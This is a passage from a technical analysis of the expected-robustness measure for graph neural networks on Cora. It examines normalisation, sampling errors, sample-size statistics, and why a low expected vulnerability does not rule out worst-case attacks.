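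For Cora, 2√N is 104.08. Suppose that the model changes its mind completely about one node, moving from probability 1 for one class to probability 1 for another. That node's row changes by −1 in one column and +1 in another, so the difference has length √2, or 1.414. Every other row of the difference is zero. The normalised distance is therefore

1.414 / 104.08 ≈ 0.014.

If k nodes flip completely between the same two classes, the distance is √(2k) / (2√N), which exceeds the threshold σ when k is greater than 2Nσ². On Cora, that takes at least 55 nodes, or about 2% of the graph, when σ is 0.1, and at least 217 nodes when σ is 0.2. The normalised σ therefore acts more like a threshold on the share of nodes that flip than on their number, and that share grows with the square of σ.

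Even this translation only works for complete flips between two classes. The same formula gives quite different results for other changes to the output of a graph of Cora's size:

| Change in output | Labels flipped | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| One node flips completely | 1 | 0.014 |
| 100 nodes flip completely between classes 1 and 2 | 100 | 0.136 |
| 50 nodes flip from class 1 to 2, and 50 from class 3 to 4 | 100 | 0.096 |
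| In a two-class problem, every node's leading class falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | 0 | 0.071 |
| In a two-class problem, every node's leading class falls from 0.51 to 0.49 | 2,708 | 0.014 |

With σ at 0.1, the first group of 100 flips counts as a failure and the second doesn't, because the spectral norm gives more weight to rows that change along the same line. With σ at 0.05, a small loss of confidence that flips no labels counts as a failure, but a change that flips every label in the graph does not.

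The scale itself is also slightly off. Abbahaddou and colleagues divide by 2√N to keep the distance between 0 and 1. If each row of the output is a set of probabilities that add up to 1, the distance can't exceed 0.71, so any σ above that guarantees a vulnerability of zero. (They describe the last layer as a sigmoid, which scores each class separately. With seven classes, the distance could then reach 1.32, because their derivation omits a factor that depends on the number of classes.)

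### Confidence affects the result

The class probabilities usually come from raw scores, called logits. In a two-class problem, a difference of +1 between the two logits gives the first class a probability of 0.731. If a perturbation moves the difference to −1, this falls to 0.269, and the label flips. Each of the two entries in the node's output row moves by 0.462, so the row changes by

0.462 × √2 ≈ 0.65.

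Dividing all the model's logits by 10 never changes which class has the highest score, so the rescaled model predicts the same labels as the original on every graph. But the same perturbation now moves the logit difference from +0.1 to −0.1 and the first probability from 0.525 to 0.475, so the row changes by only 0.07. For one node, without normalisation, the perturbation would count as a failure of the original model but not of the rescaled one at any σ between 0.07 and 0.65.

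Dividing the logits by a large enough number brings the expected vulnerability close to zero at any fixed σ, without preventing any label changes. This matters when researchers compare defences. For example, GCORN's constraint on its weight matrices may also make its outputs less confident than a plain GCN's, so some of the difference between their expected vulnerabilities could come from confidence rather than resistance to label changes.

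One solution is to count flipped labels. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an earlier measure by Webb and colleagues, which subtracts the true class's logit from the highest logit among the other classes. The perturbation succeeds if this difference is zero or more. Dividing the logits by 10 doesn't change the sign of the difference, so the measure gives the same result for both models. The measure requires the true label, but a researcher without one could use the model's original prediction.

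A threshold on continuous outputs can still be useful. For example, a doctor may care that a patient's predicted risk fell from 0.95 to 0.55 even if the predicted label is the same. σ should reflect how large an output change matters in the application, and the probabilities must be meaningful and comparable across models.

### What the experimenter still has to choose

Abbahaddou and colleagues call expected vulnerability attack-independent and model-agnostic. Both labels are accurate, because measuring it doesn't require running an attack and works for any model that produces outputs. But the result still depends on how the evaluator chooses the distribution of perturbations, the norm, ε and σ.

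The probability of failure depends on how the alterations are distributed. In an example with one feature, an alteration z can be anything from −1 to 1, and the model fails whenever z is greater than 0.8. The probability of failure is 10% under a uniform distribution, 2% if small alterations are more likely (with a density of 1 − |z|), and 18% if large ones are more likely (with a density of |z|). The model, the perturbation set and the worst case are the same under all three distributions.

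A uniform distribution assigns equal probability to equal volumes of the perturbation set, and nothing suggests that attackers or accidental errors behave this way. This weakens the argument that expected robustness takes the likelihood of attacks into account. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) also defines robustness relative to a perturbation distribution, but treats that distribution as unknown. Abbahaddou and colleagues likewise recommend their measure for unknown attack distributions, yet the uniform distribution is only one guess at what those are.

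The norm determines which changes are in the set. In two dimensions, limiting a change's ordinary length to 1 allows a disc with an area of 3.14, while limiting its largest coordinate to 1 allows a square with an area of 4. If the model fails only in the corners of the square, outside the disc, its vulnerability is zero under the first norm and positive under the second.

Increasing ε can lower expected vulnerability, even though it can never raise true worst-case accuracy, since a larger perturbation set contains all the alterations in a smaller one. For example, if a model fails only when z is between 0.8 and 1, a uniform draw from −1 to 1 produces a failure 10% of the time. A uniform draw from −2 to 2 does so only 5% of the time, because the added alterations are all harmless.

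Raising σ can only lower the vulnerability or leave it unchanged. But the ranking of two models can change with σ, as it does for M and N above. When Abbahaddou and colleagues compare their estimate for Cora with its theoretical upper bound, they plot both over a range of σ values. Such a curve is more informative than a single value because it shows whether a comparison depends on the choice of σ.

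### When the perturbation changes the correct label

Expected robustness assumes that a model should keep its prediction when the graph changes slightly. This is reasonable for a photograph with a few altered pixels, which a person can still recognise. It is harder to justify for a node with three edges, because replacing all three may change the node's true class, and a good model should then change its prediction.

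Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. The correct label of an altered node in Cora is unknown, so they used artificial graphs generated by a known random process. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Each node's features are random numbers centred on its class's average, and two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. They chose these probabilities to give nodes about as many same-class and different-class edges as in Cora, or roughly four edges per node in total.

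Because the process is known, Gosch and colleagues could calculate any node's most likely class before and after a change to its edges, and they treated that class as the correct label. They then added edges between each target node and nodes of the other class, and counted how many targets' correct labels changed. They repeated this for features of different quality, measured by the accuracy the best possible classifier could reach without using edges.

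| Edges added to each target | Features alone: 51% accuracy | 68% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| The node's own number of edges, plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When node features are uninformative, adding a single edge changes the correct label of one node in seven. If the features alone are enough to determine the label, even large changes to the edges rarely affect it. Standard perturbation sets for edges include all of these changes, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

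Gosch and colleagues call a model "over-robust" if it keeps its originally correct prediction after the correct label has changed. They tested several GNNs with an attack that connects each target to the most similar nodes of the other class, with a budget equal to the target's number of edges. At a feature quality of 59%, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness. With Nettack, a stronger attack, the figure was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

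The evidence from real graphs is more indirect. On Cora-ML, half the nodes with only one edge kept their predicted label through more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant nodes, but they could not know the correct labels after the changes.

Accuracy under attack can have this problem because it compares predictions on every altered graph with the original labels. A model loses accuracy when it correctly changes its prediction to match a changed label, while an over-robust model that keeps its original prediction does not. Gosch and colleagues found that accounting for changed labels left the ranking of models the same when the attack was strong, but could change it considerably when the attack was weak.

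Expected vulnerability has the same problem, since it compares the output for every draw with the original output. Suppose a node has one feature, with a value of 0.5, and its correct label is "positive" when the feature is above zero and "negative" when it is below. Adding a uniform perturbation between −1 and 1 takes the feature below zero 25% of the time. A perfect classifier changes its label in exactly those cases, so its vulnerability is 25% if every label change counts as a failure. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a vulnerability of zero, although it is wrong in 25% of the draws.

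Gosch and colleagues only studied changes to edges, and their table gives the share of nodes for which a harmful choice of edges exists, not the share of random draws that change a label. We therefore can't use it to work out how much of a measured expected vulnerability comes from changed labels. For features, much depends on ε, the furthest that each node's row of features may move, which Abbahaddou and colleagues set to 10 in their main estimates. If their normalisation makes the entries of each row add up to 1, the original row has a length of at most 1, so a perturbation could be ten times as long as the row that describes the paper. It is doubtful that a paper changed this much would still have the same correct label.

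On artificial graphs, researchers could avoid the problem by discarding the draws that change the correct label before computing either measure, but they can't check for such changes on real graphs. A smaller ε makes these changes less common, but in the artificial graphs with the least informative features, a budget of one edge, the smallest possible, was still enough to change 14.3% of the correct labels.

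## How is expected robustness estimated by random sampling?

No formula gives the expected vulnerability of a trained GNN, so Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw altered graphs at random and calculate the fraction that change the model's output by more than σ. This fraction is an unbiased estimate if the draws are uniform over the perturbation set. The published procedure doesn't quite draw uniformly, which is harder than it sounds.

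### The algorithm for feature changes

The edges stay fixed. An alteration is a table of noise, Z, with one row for each of the n nodes and one column for each of the K features, and the altered features are X′ = X + Z. Any Z is allowed if none of its rows is longer than ε. Each draw has five steps:

1. Draw a radius r between 0 and ε, which will be the length of the longest row of Z.
2. Pick one node at random and give its row the length r. Draw a length between 0 and r for every other row.
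3. Turn each length into a row of K numbers.
4. Add Z to X and run the model on the result.
5. Compare the output with the output for the clean graph, and count a failure if the distance between them is greater than σ.

An outer loop repeats this for every clean graph in the dataset and averages the results. Cora is a single graph, so the loop runs once.

In steps 1 and 2, longer lengths must be more likely than shorter ones because most of a ball's volume lies far from its centre. With two features, a disc of half the radius has a quarter of the area, so a quarter of the draws should fall within it. With K features, the share is (1/2)ᴷ. Drawing U uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting the length to εU^(1/K) gives the right proportions.

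For step 3, the algorithm cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at K − 1 random points, which gives K pieces whose lengths add up to 1. Under the L2 norm (ordinary length), it takes the square root of each piece's length, multiplies it by the row's length and gives the result a random sign.

Suppose there are two nodes with two features each, and ε is 1. If the first random number is 0.49, the radius is √0.49 = 0.7, which is assigned to node 2. If the second is 0.25, node 1's noise has length 0.7 × √0.25 = 0.35. Each length is then split between the node's two features. For node 2, a random cut at 0.36 divides the interval from 0 to 1 into parts of 0.36 and 0.64, whose square roots are 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying these by 0.7 and adding signs might give the noise (0.42, −0.56). For node 1, a cut at 0.64 might give (−0.28, 0.21) in the same way. The model is run once on the altered features. If its output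 changes by 0.07 and σ is 0.1, the change is below σ and the draw is not a failure.

The whole procedure costs one run of the model per draw, plus one for the clean graph.

### How large is a perturbation of length 10?

Abbahaddou and colleagues use the L2 norm, set ε to 10 and take 100 draws per graph. They divide the output distance by twice the square root of the number of nodes. Abbahaddou's doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2025), uses the same settings.

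Whether 10 is large depends on how long the feature rows are. The 2024 paper describes the features as normalised, but this can mean several procedures with very different results. The table shows what each would do to a paper in Cora that contains 18 of the dataset's 1,433 words.

| Treatment of the features | Length of the row | ε = 10 as a multiple of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each row by its sum | 0.24 | 42 |
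| Scale each row to length 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Leave the zeros and ones | 4.24 | 2.4 |
| Give each feature mean 0 and variance 1 | about 38 (average over all papers) | 0.26 |

Under the first treatment, which is common for Cora, the noise would overwhelm the features. A perturbation of length 10 spread over 1,433 entries typically changes each entry by 0.26, while each word in the paper has a value of only 0.056. Under the last treatment, the noise would disturb the features moderately.

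The paper's other experiments give only an unreliable hint about the normalisation. In one, a random attack adds standard Gaussian noise multiplied by a factor ψ. With ψ at 0.5, the noise in each row of Cora should have a length of about 19, yet an undefended GCN keeps 68.4% accuracy, which would be surprising if the original rows had a length of 0.24. But the GCN's accuracy falls to 41.7% with ψ at 1, while a combined attack with ψ at 5 and changed edges leaves it at 76.7%, so ψ is probably defined differently in the two experiments. Anyone reproducing the estimates would need to check the normalisation in the code that Abbahaddou and colleagues released.

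Abbahaddou and colleagues also change the budget within the paper, lowering ε from 10 in the main setting to 0.1 when they compare estimated vulnerability with its theoretical upper bound. Their bound is proportional to ε, so a bound of 0.05 in that experiment would become 5 at ε = 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The radius has the wrong distribution

For step 1, Abbahaddou and colleagues rely on their Lemma 5.1, which gives the density of the longest row's length as

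(K/ε)(r/ε)^(K−1).

This is correct for a single row, but a graph has n of them. In a uniform draw, the rows are independent, because the limit on one row places no restriction on the others. Each row is shorter than r with probability (r/ε)ᴷ, so all n are shorter than r with probability (r/ε)^(nK). The density of the longest length is therefore

(nK/ε)(r/ε)^(nK−1).

The proof goes wrong in its first step, where the density is said not to depend on n because a table of noise whose longest row has length r exists exactly when a single row of length r exists. That equivalence shows only that the same lengths are possible in both cases, not that they are equally likely. The maximum of 100 dice can be any number from 1 to 6, as with one die, but it is almost always 6. The thesis repeats the lemma without correcting it.

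The mistake also makes the other rows too short, because step 2 draws their lengths between 0 and r. The effect is large in a small graph with few features. The table compares the published procedure with a truly uniform one and gives all lengths as a share of ε.

| | 100 nodes, 2 features: published | 100 nodes, 2 features: uniform | Cora: published | Cora: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the longest row | 0.667 | 0.995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
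| Average length of all rows | 0.447 | 0.667 | 0.9986 | 0.9993 |
| Chance that some row is longer than 0.9 | 19% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a model failed whenever any node's features changed by more than 0.9ε, the published procedure would estimate its vulnerability on the small graph at about 19%, although the true value is nearly 100%.

On Cora, the procedure shortens the average row by only 0.07%, which should make almost no difference to a GNN whose output changes gradually with its input. With 1,433 features, nearly all the volume of the ball is close to its surface, so any procedure that samples roughly in proportion to volume produces rows of nearly full length. When ε is 10, a uniformly drawn row has about a one in 1.8 million chance of being shorter than 9.9. A hundred draws on Cora contain 270,800 rows, so most sets of a hundred draws would not include a row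 that short.

The perturbation set includes every change up to length 10, but the sampled changes are all almost exactly length 10 and affect all 2,708 papers at once. They are close to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.26 in every entry. Smaller changes, and changes to only a few papers, therefore have practically no weight in the estimate. Measuring robustness to smaller changes requires repeating the estimate with a smaller ε.

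### The direction isn't uniform either

A separate problem is that cutting an interval at random in step 3 doesn't give a uniform direction for the L2 norm, which Abbahaddou and colleagues use. It would for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a row's entries.

With two features, the noise is a point on a circle. A uniform draw falls within 10 degrees of an axis 22% of the time, because those arcs make up 80 of the 360 degrees. The published method puts only 6% of its draws there and favours the diagonals, where both features change by similar amounts. It therefore rarely tests a change that falls almost entirely on one feature, and could overestimate the robustness of a model that is fragile to such changes.

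The reason has to do with how much of the total each entry should receive. *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓₚⁿ-ball* builds points in such balls from random numbers g whose absolute values, raised to the power p, follow a gamma distribution. When p is 1, this is the exponential distribution. Dividing K exponential numbers by their sum gives the same result as cutting an interval at K − 1 random points, so the method works. When p is 2, the squares of the entries should vary more than that, with many very small shares and a few large ones. Random cuts make the shares too even. (For the L∞ norm, which takes the largest entry, Abbahaddou and colleagues use a different rule, and that one is correct.)

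The uneven directions hardly matter for a GCN on Cora. The first layer computes weighted sums of the 1,433 features, and the noise in any weighted sum has exactly the same variance under both methods. If the sum draws on many features, the whole distribution of the noise is also nearly the same, because adding many small independent effects produces a bell curve.

The exception is a model that responds to single features. Suppose a filter reacts only when the noise in one particular entry is more than twice its typical size. Even with 1,433 features, it reacts in 4.6% of uniform draws but only 1.8% of draws with the published method.

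### A simpler sampler

Both problems disappear if each row is drawn separately. For every node i, draw K independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, call the resulting row gᵢ, draw Uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, and set

Zᵢ = ε Uᵢ^(1/K) gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖.

Dividing gᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and every direction is equally likely because the normal distribution is the same in every direction. The factor εUᵢ^(1/K) then gives the row a length with the right distribution. We don't need to choose a longest row first, because the length of the longest of the n independent rows already has the density with nK in it.

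The sampling method is standard. *Geometry of ℓₚⁿ-balls* (2018) credits the general result to Schechtman and Zinn, and says Rachev and Rüschendorf discovered it independently. *Hölder's inequality and its reverse* (2022) states the result for any p of at least 1, using "p-generalised Gaussian" numbers in place of normal ones. *Large deviations, moderate deviations, and the KLS conjecture* (2020) notes that these are standard normal numbers when p = 2.

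For other Lp norms, "a uniform direction" can mean two things. One can spread points evenly over the surface of the ball, or give each patch of the surface a share of the points proportional to the volume between that patch and the ball's center. *Gaussian fluctuations for high-dimensional random projections of ℓₚⁿ-balls* (2017) points out that the two methods agree only when p is 1, 2 or ∞. Sampling the ball uniformly requires the second method.

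### How many draws are enough?

Each draw is a failure or it isn't, so the estimate has the same statistics as a series of coin tosses. If the true expected vulnerability is v and there are L independent draws, the standard error is

√(v(1 − v)/L).

With 100 draws, the standard error of the estimate is 0.05 when the true vulnerability v is 0.5, and 0.03 when v is 0.1. An estimate of 0.50 from the published settings therefore has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10. That is precise enough to distinguish a fragile model from a stable one, but not to rank two models whose vulnerabilities are 0.45 and 0.50.

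The standard error is misleading when no draw fails, because an estimate of zero gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the values of v that make this result unlikely. The probability of no failures in 100 draws is (1 − v)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when v is about 0.03. After 100 draws without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the vulnerability is below 3%. A model with a true vulnerability of 1% would show no failures in 37% of such experiments. Supporting a claim of robustness at γ = 0.01 with the same confidence requires 299 draws without a failure, and at γ = 0.001 about 3,000.

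Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds whatever the true vulnerability is. The probability that the estimate is wrong by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Lt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for L gives

L = ln(40) / (2t²),

which comes to 18,445 draws for a margin of ±0.01.

| Draws | Standard error if v is 0.5 | 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality | 95% upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
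| 100 | 0.050 | ±0.136 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | ±0.043 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | ±0.014 | 0.030% |
| 18,445 | 0.004 | ±0.010 | 0.016% |

Hoeffding's margin is conservative. If v is close to 0.1, about 3,500 draws are enough for ±0.01. But even 18,445 draws would take little time on a graph the size of Cora, so there is little reason to stop at 100. Abbahaddou and colleagues report that training a GCN on Cora for 300 passes through the data took 2.8 seconds, and each pass involved more computation than a single run of the trained model. At that speed, 18,445 runs would take less than three minutes, not counting the time to generate the noise.

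A researcher who saves the output distance from each draw can also compute the vulnerability for every σ without running the model again. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees the same margin for the whole curve of vulnerability against σ at once, so 18,445 draws are enough to keep every point within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence.

Comparisons between two models are more precise if both receive the same altered graphs, and the gain depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose one model fails on 30% of draws and the other on 25%. With 100 separate draws for each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.063, which is larger than the 0.05 difference. If the models share the same 100 draws, and the second fails only where the first does, the standard error falls to 0.022.

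Abbahaddou and colleagues tested the effect of the number of draws on Cora by repeating the estimate ten times at each sample size. They report that the variance was almost constant from 40 draws onwards, and conclude that a few samples are enough. However, the standard deviation of the estimate should fall by 37% between 40 and 100 draws. A standard deviation computed from only ten repetitions is uncertain by about a quarter, so a fall of this size could easily go unnoticed in a plot. A spread that has stopped shrinking visibly also isn't necessarily small, since the standard error at 40 draws can still be as high as 0.08.

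### More draws can't replace more training runs

These margins apply to a single trained model. Training the same architecture again from different starting weights produces a model with a different true vulnerability. The 2024 paper repeated each experiment ten times to reduce the effect of the starting weights, and the GCN's accuracy on Cora had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points even without an attack.

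The two sources of error matter for different questions. Someone who is about to deploy a particular model needs only the sampling error. Someone who claims that GCORN, the defence from the same paper, is generally more robust than a GCN has to account for training as well. If the true vulnerability varies between M training runs with variance s² around an average of v, and each run gets L draws, the standard error of the average estimate is approximately

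√((s² + v(1 − v)/L) / M).

Only the second term shrinks when L increases. In a made-up case where v is 0.30 and s is 0.08, the standard errors are as follows:

| Training runs | Draws per run | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.015 |

When most of the error comes from differences between trained models, taking a hundred times as many draws barely improves the average, while training four times as many models roughly halves the error. A researcher can check whether sampling or training contributes more error by repeating the estimate several times on one trained model and comparing that spread with the spread between models. A single error bar that combines the two doesn't show whether more draws or more trained models would reduce the error.

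### Why the draws don't have to cover the perturbation set

Abbahaddou and colleagues also give a formula for the minimum number of draws, and it leads to a very different answer. They reason that an estimate is reliable when the draws leave no large gaps in the perturbation set. For a smaller ball of radius r that lies inside the set, they calculate the probability that all L draws miss it, and require this to be at most α. The formula is

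L ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − (r/ε)ᴷ).

On Cora, with α = 0.05 and r = ε/2, the smaller ball contains (1/2)¹⁴³³ of the volume, so the formula requires about 7 × 10⁴³¹ draws. This number is too low because it treats the noise as a single row. For all 2,708 rows together, the required number has more than a million digits. With the 100 draws that the paper uses, the formula guarantees coverage only of balls with a radius of at least 9.975 inside a ball of radius 10, but the argument is meant to apply to balls much smaller than ε.

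We can estimate a probability without sampling every part of the space. A pollster can measure a party's support without interviewing someone in every street, because the margin of error depends on how many people are interviewed. Similarly, K doesn't appear in the standard error or in Hoeffding's inequality, so a hundred uniform draws are as precise with 1,433 features as with two.

The argument about gaps comes from quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which place points in a regular pattern instead of drawing them independently, so their error depends on how even the pattern is. With independent draws, a region that the sample misses can distort the estimate only in proportion to its share of the volume, and a ball of half the radius has a share of about 10⁻⁴³¹. A search for the worst case would need coverage, because it has to find every harmful perturbation in the set, including those in regions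 this small.

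## Does a low expected vulnerability rule out a successful attack?

Even after 18,445 random draws without a failure, an attacker might still succeed. Lemma 3.2 of Abbahaddou and colleagues, however, states that a model with expected robustness at level γ is also "worst-case" robust at level γ, for the same distances and budget. They conclude that their theoretical analysis applies equally to worst-case attacks, and Abbahaddou's thesis repeats the lemma unchanged.

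The lemma doesn't justify inferring from a low expected vulnerability that no attack will succeed. A model's expected vulnerability can be so low that nobody would ever see a failure under random sampling, while an attack that uses a fifth of the budget still succeeds. The paper's upper bound on expected vulnerability does cover the worst case, but for a reason unrelated to the lemma.

### What the proof bounds

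The proof collects the worst-case attacks within the budget in a set W. Since W is part of the perturbation set, any draw that lands in W and causes a failure is also a draw from B_ε(G) that causes a failure. Therefore

P[G′ is in W and d(f(G′), f(G)) > σ] ≤ P[d(f(G′), f(G)) > σ] ≤ γ,

where G′ is a random draw from B_ε(G).

This is correct, and would be for any subset W. But the left-hand side is the probability of drawing a worst-case attack by chance, and attackers don't choose at random. An attacker who knows how to find a harmful graph can succeed every time, however low that probability is. Worst-case robustness requires W to contain no harmful graphs, and a bound on the probability of drawing one can't establish this.

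In the earlier toy case, where one of ten altered graphs is harmful, W contains only that graph. Both probabilities are 1/10, so the inequality holds, but an attacker who searches all ten still succeeds. If we instead read the left-hand side as the probability of failure given that the draw is in W, it would be 1 and the inequality would be false.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also suggest that adjusting σ can isolate the worst cases. This works in principle if the model's output changes continuously with its input, because expected vulnerability then reaches zero only when σ rises to the largest output change in the perturbation set. But as σ approaches this value, fewer perturbations change the output by more than σ, so an estimate from random draws will usually reach zero while σ is still well below the largest change.

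If no perturbation in the set causes a failure, expected vulnerability is zero. For a continuous model, a vulnerability of exactly zero also means that no perturbation causes a failure, because any that did would have neighbours that also cause one, and together they would take up some volume. However, sampling can't distinguish exactly zero from a very small vulnerability, which doesn't rule out a successful attack.

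### A counterexample with as many features as Cora

A made-up linear classifier shows how low expected vulnerability can be even when an attack can succeed. It takes 1,433 features, as a model for Cora does, and gives a paper with features x the score w·x + b, where the weight vector w has L2 length 1. It predicts class A if the score is positive. One paper has a score of 0.2, so its margin is also 0.2. The noise z added to its features may have any L2 length up to 1.

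The best attack sets z to −w, which lowers the score from 0.2 to −0.8. Noise of length just over 0.2 is enough to flip the label.

A random draw changes the score by w·z. All directions are equally likely, so w·z has the same distribution as a single entry of z. The squares of the 1,433 entries add up to at most 1, so most entries must be small. In a uniform draw from the ball, one entry has a standard deviation of 1/√(K + 2), where K is the number of features, which here is 1/√1435, or about 0.026. The margin is 7.6 times this standard deviation, and under the exact distribution the probability that a draw flips the label is about 10⁻¹⁴.

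| Margin of the paper | Probability that a random draw flips the label | Can an attack within the budget flip it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 2.9% | Yes |
| 0.10 | about 1 in 14,000 | Yes |
| 0.20 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | Yes |
| 1.10 | 0 | No |

A tester running about 107 passes a second, the speed at which Abbahaddou and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora, would wait about 30,000 years on average for the first failure at a margin of 0.20. If a flipped label counts as a failure, the classifier has expected robustness at any γ a researcher might reasonably choose. Lemma 3.2 would then imply that it is also worst-case robust, even though the attack can be worked out in one line of algebra.

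The example resembles the simplified GCN, Ã²XW, that Nettack uses as a surrogate. That model is linear in the features, so the difference between two classes' scores is a linear score of the same kind.

### Averaging over neighbours widens the gap

A GCN also mixes the features of several nodes. Suppose the classifier scores a node by averaging four feature rows, the node's own and those of three neighbours. Suppose also that each row may change by a vector of length up to 1, as under the maximum-based distance of Abbahaddou and colleagues.

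When the attacker adds −w to all four rows, their average also moves by −w, so the score still falls by 1. Random changes to the four rows are independent and partly cancel, which halves the standard deviation of the shift to 0.013. The margin of 0.2 is now about 15 standard deviations, and the probability of a random flip falls from 10⁻¹⁴ to roughly 10⁻⁵². An attacker who controls only one of the four rows can still lower the score by 0.25, which is enough to flip the label.

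With m rows of equal weight, the typical random shift shrinks by a factor of √m, while the largest possible shift stays the same. Mixing features over a neighbourhood therefore makes a node look more robust under random sampling without protecting it from a coordinated attack. A difference in expected vulnerability between two architectures could partly reflect how many nodes each one averages.

### How the gap grows with dimension

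Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. They compare the shortest change in any direction that flips a label with the shortest change that does so along one random direction. For a linear classifier with d input features, the second is typically about √d times as long as the first. In the example, the label flips at a length of 0.2 in the best direction, so a random direction would need a length of around 0.2 × √1433 = 7.6, well beyond the budget of 1. (The exact length varies a lot from one random direction to another.)

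An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), illustrates the effect with a classification task in which the shortest successful attack has a length of 0.1, regardless of the number of features. With 2,500 features, the linear classifier tolerates uniform random noise at least 15 times as long as that attack.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mostly random attacker, who receives m random directions and looks for the best combination of them. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the shortest one overall. In the Cora-sized example, 100 random directions out of 1,433 are usually enough to shift the score by √(100/1433) = 0.26, which exceeds the margin, although a fully random draw would practically never succeed.

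For nonlinear classifiers, the result assumes that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. With one random direction and 1,433 features, their condition requires this radius to be more than 7,000 times the distance from the data point to the boundary. This condition is demanding, but the result may hold without it.

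Their experiments suggest that real networks come close enough. They tested four combinations of image classifier and dataset, with 1,000 images each, and compared the measured lengths with those predicted by √(d/m). The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the attacker was limited to a hundredth of the dimensions. For one image, random noise had to be plainly visible before a network called VGG-F misclassified a cauliflower as an artichoke, while the worst-case change was far smaller.

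None of these experiments used graphs. When the graph's edges are fixed, a GCN with ReLU is piecewise linear, so its class boundaries have kinks, while the theorem requires smooth boundaries. The size of the gap for a trained GCN is therefore uncertain. But the linear example disproves the lemma, and the image results give no reason to expect that nonlinear layers remove the gap.

### Where the upper bound comes from

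Abbahaddou and colleagues also derive an upper bound on expected vulnerability from the model's weights. Their Theorem 4.1 applies to feature changes in a GCN with L layers.

The first step follows a change through the network. Let Δᵤ⁽ˡ⁾ be the size of the change in node u's row after layer l. The function φ never enlarges a difference, the weight matrix enlarges it by at most its norm ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖, and Ã mixes the changes of neighbouring nodes. This gives

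Δᵤ⁽ˡ⁾ ≤ ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ × (sum over v of Ãᵤᵥ Δᵥ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

Every row of input features changes by at most ε. Applying the inequality once per layer therefore gives

Δᵤ⁽ᴸ⁾ ≤ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ × … × ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ × ŵᵤ × ε.

The term ŵᵤ is a sum over all walks that start at node u and follow L edges, including self-connections. Each walk counts with a weight, the product of the entries of Ã along it. If ŵ_G is the largest ŵᵤ in the graph, then

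C = ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ × … × ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖ × ŵ_G

is a Lipschitz constant, which means that no feature change of size ε can move any node's output by more than Cε.

The second step turns this limit into a probability with Markov's inequality. If D is a random quantity that is never negative, the probability that D exceeds σ is at most its average divided by σ. Here D is the change in the output, and its average can't be more than Cε because no single value is. The result is

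Adv_ε[f] ≤ Cε/σ,

and Abbahaddou and colleagues use the right-hand side as γ. This version limits the largest change at any node. A second version limits a distance that adds up changes over the nodes, and it replaces ŵ_G with the sum of all the ŵᵤ.

The published theorem gives the length of the walks as L − 1, which is one step too short. A hub with eight neighbours that have no other edges shows why. In a one-layer GCN with self-connections and a weight of 1, raising every node's feature by ε raises the hub's output by

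(1/9 + 8/√18) ε ≈ 2.0 ε.

Walks of length one give the correct value, whereas length zero would give ŵᵤ = 1 and a limit of ε, which is too low.

The same example casts doubt on the paper's interpretation of the theorem, that sparser graphs have a lower bound. If all nodes in a graph have the same number of edges, each row of Ã adds up to 1, so ŵᵤ is 1 both for a ring and for a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes. The hub's graph has fewer edges than nodes but a higher bound. Because Ã divides by the square roots of the numbers of edges, the sum depends on how unevenly the edges are spread, not on density alone.

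### Why the bound is a worst-case guarantee

Markov's inequality adds nothing to the first step. If Cε/σ is less than 1, then Cε is less than σ, and no perturbation in the set can change the output by more than σ. The expected vulnerability is exactly zero, and so is the number of successful attacks. If Cε/σ is greater than 1, the inequality only limits a probability to a number above 1, which every probability satisfies anyway. (At exactly 1, failures are still impossible, because a failure requires a change greater than σ.)

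With σ at 0.1, for instance, the possible cases look like this:

| Largest possible change, Cε | Bound, γ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | No perturbation causes a failure |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | No perturbation causes a failure |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | Nothing |
| 0.50 | 5 | Nothing |

When the bound is 0.3, the true failure rate is zero, not just at most 30%. The bound therefore gives either a complete guarantee for the chosen σ or no information.

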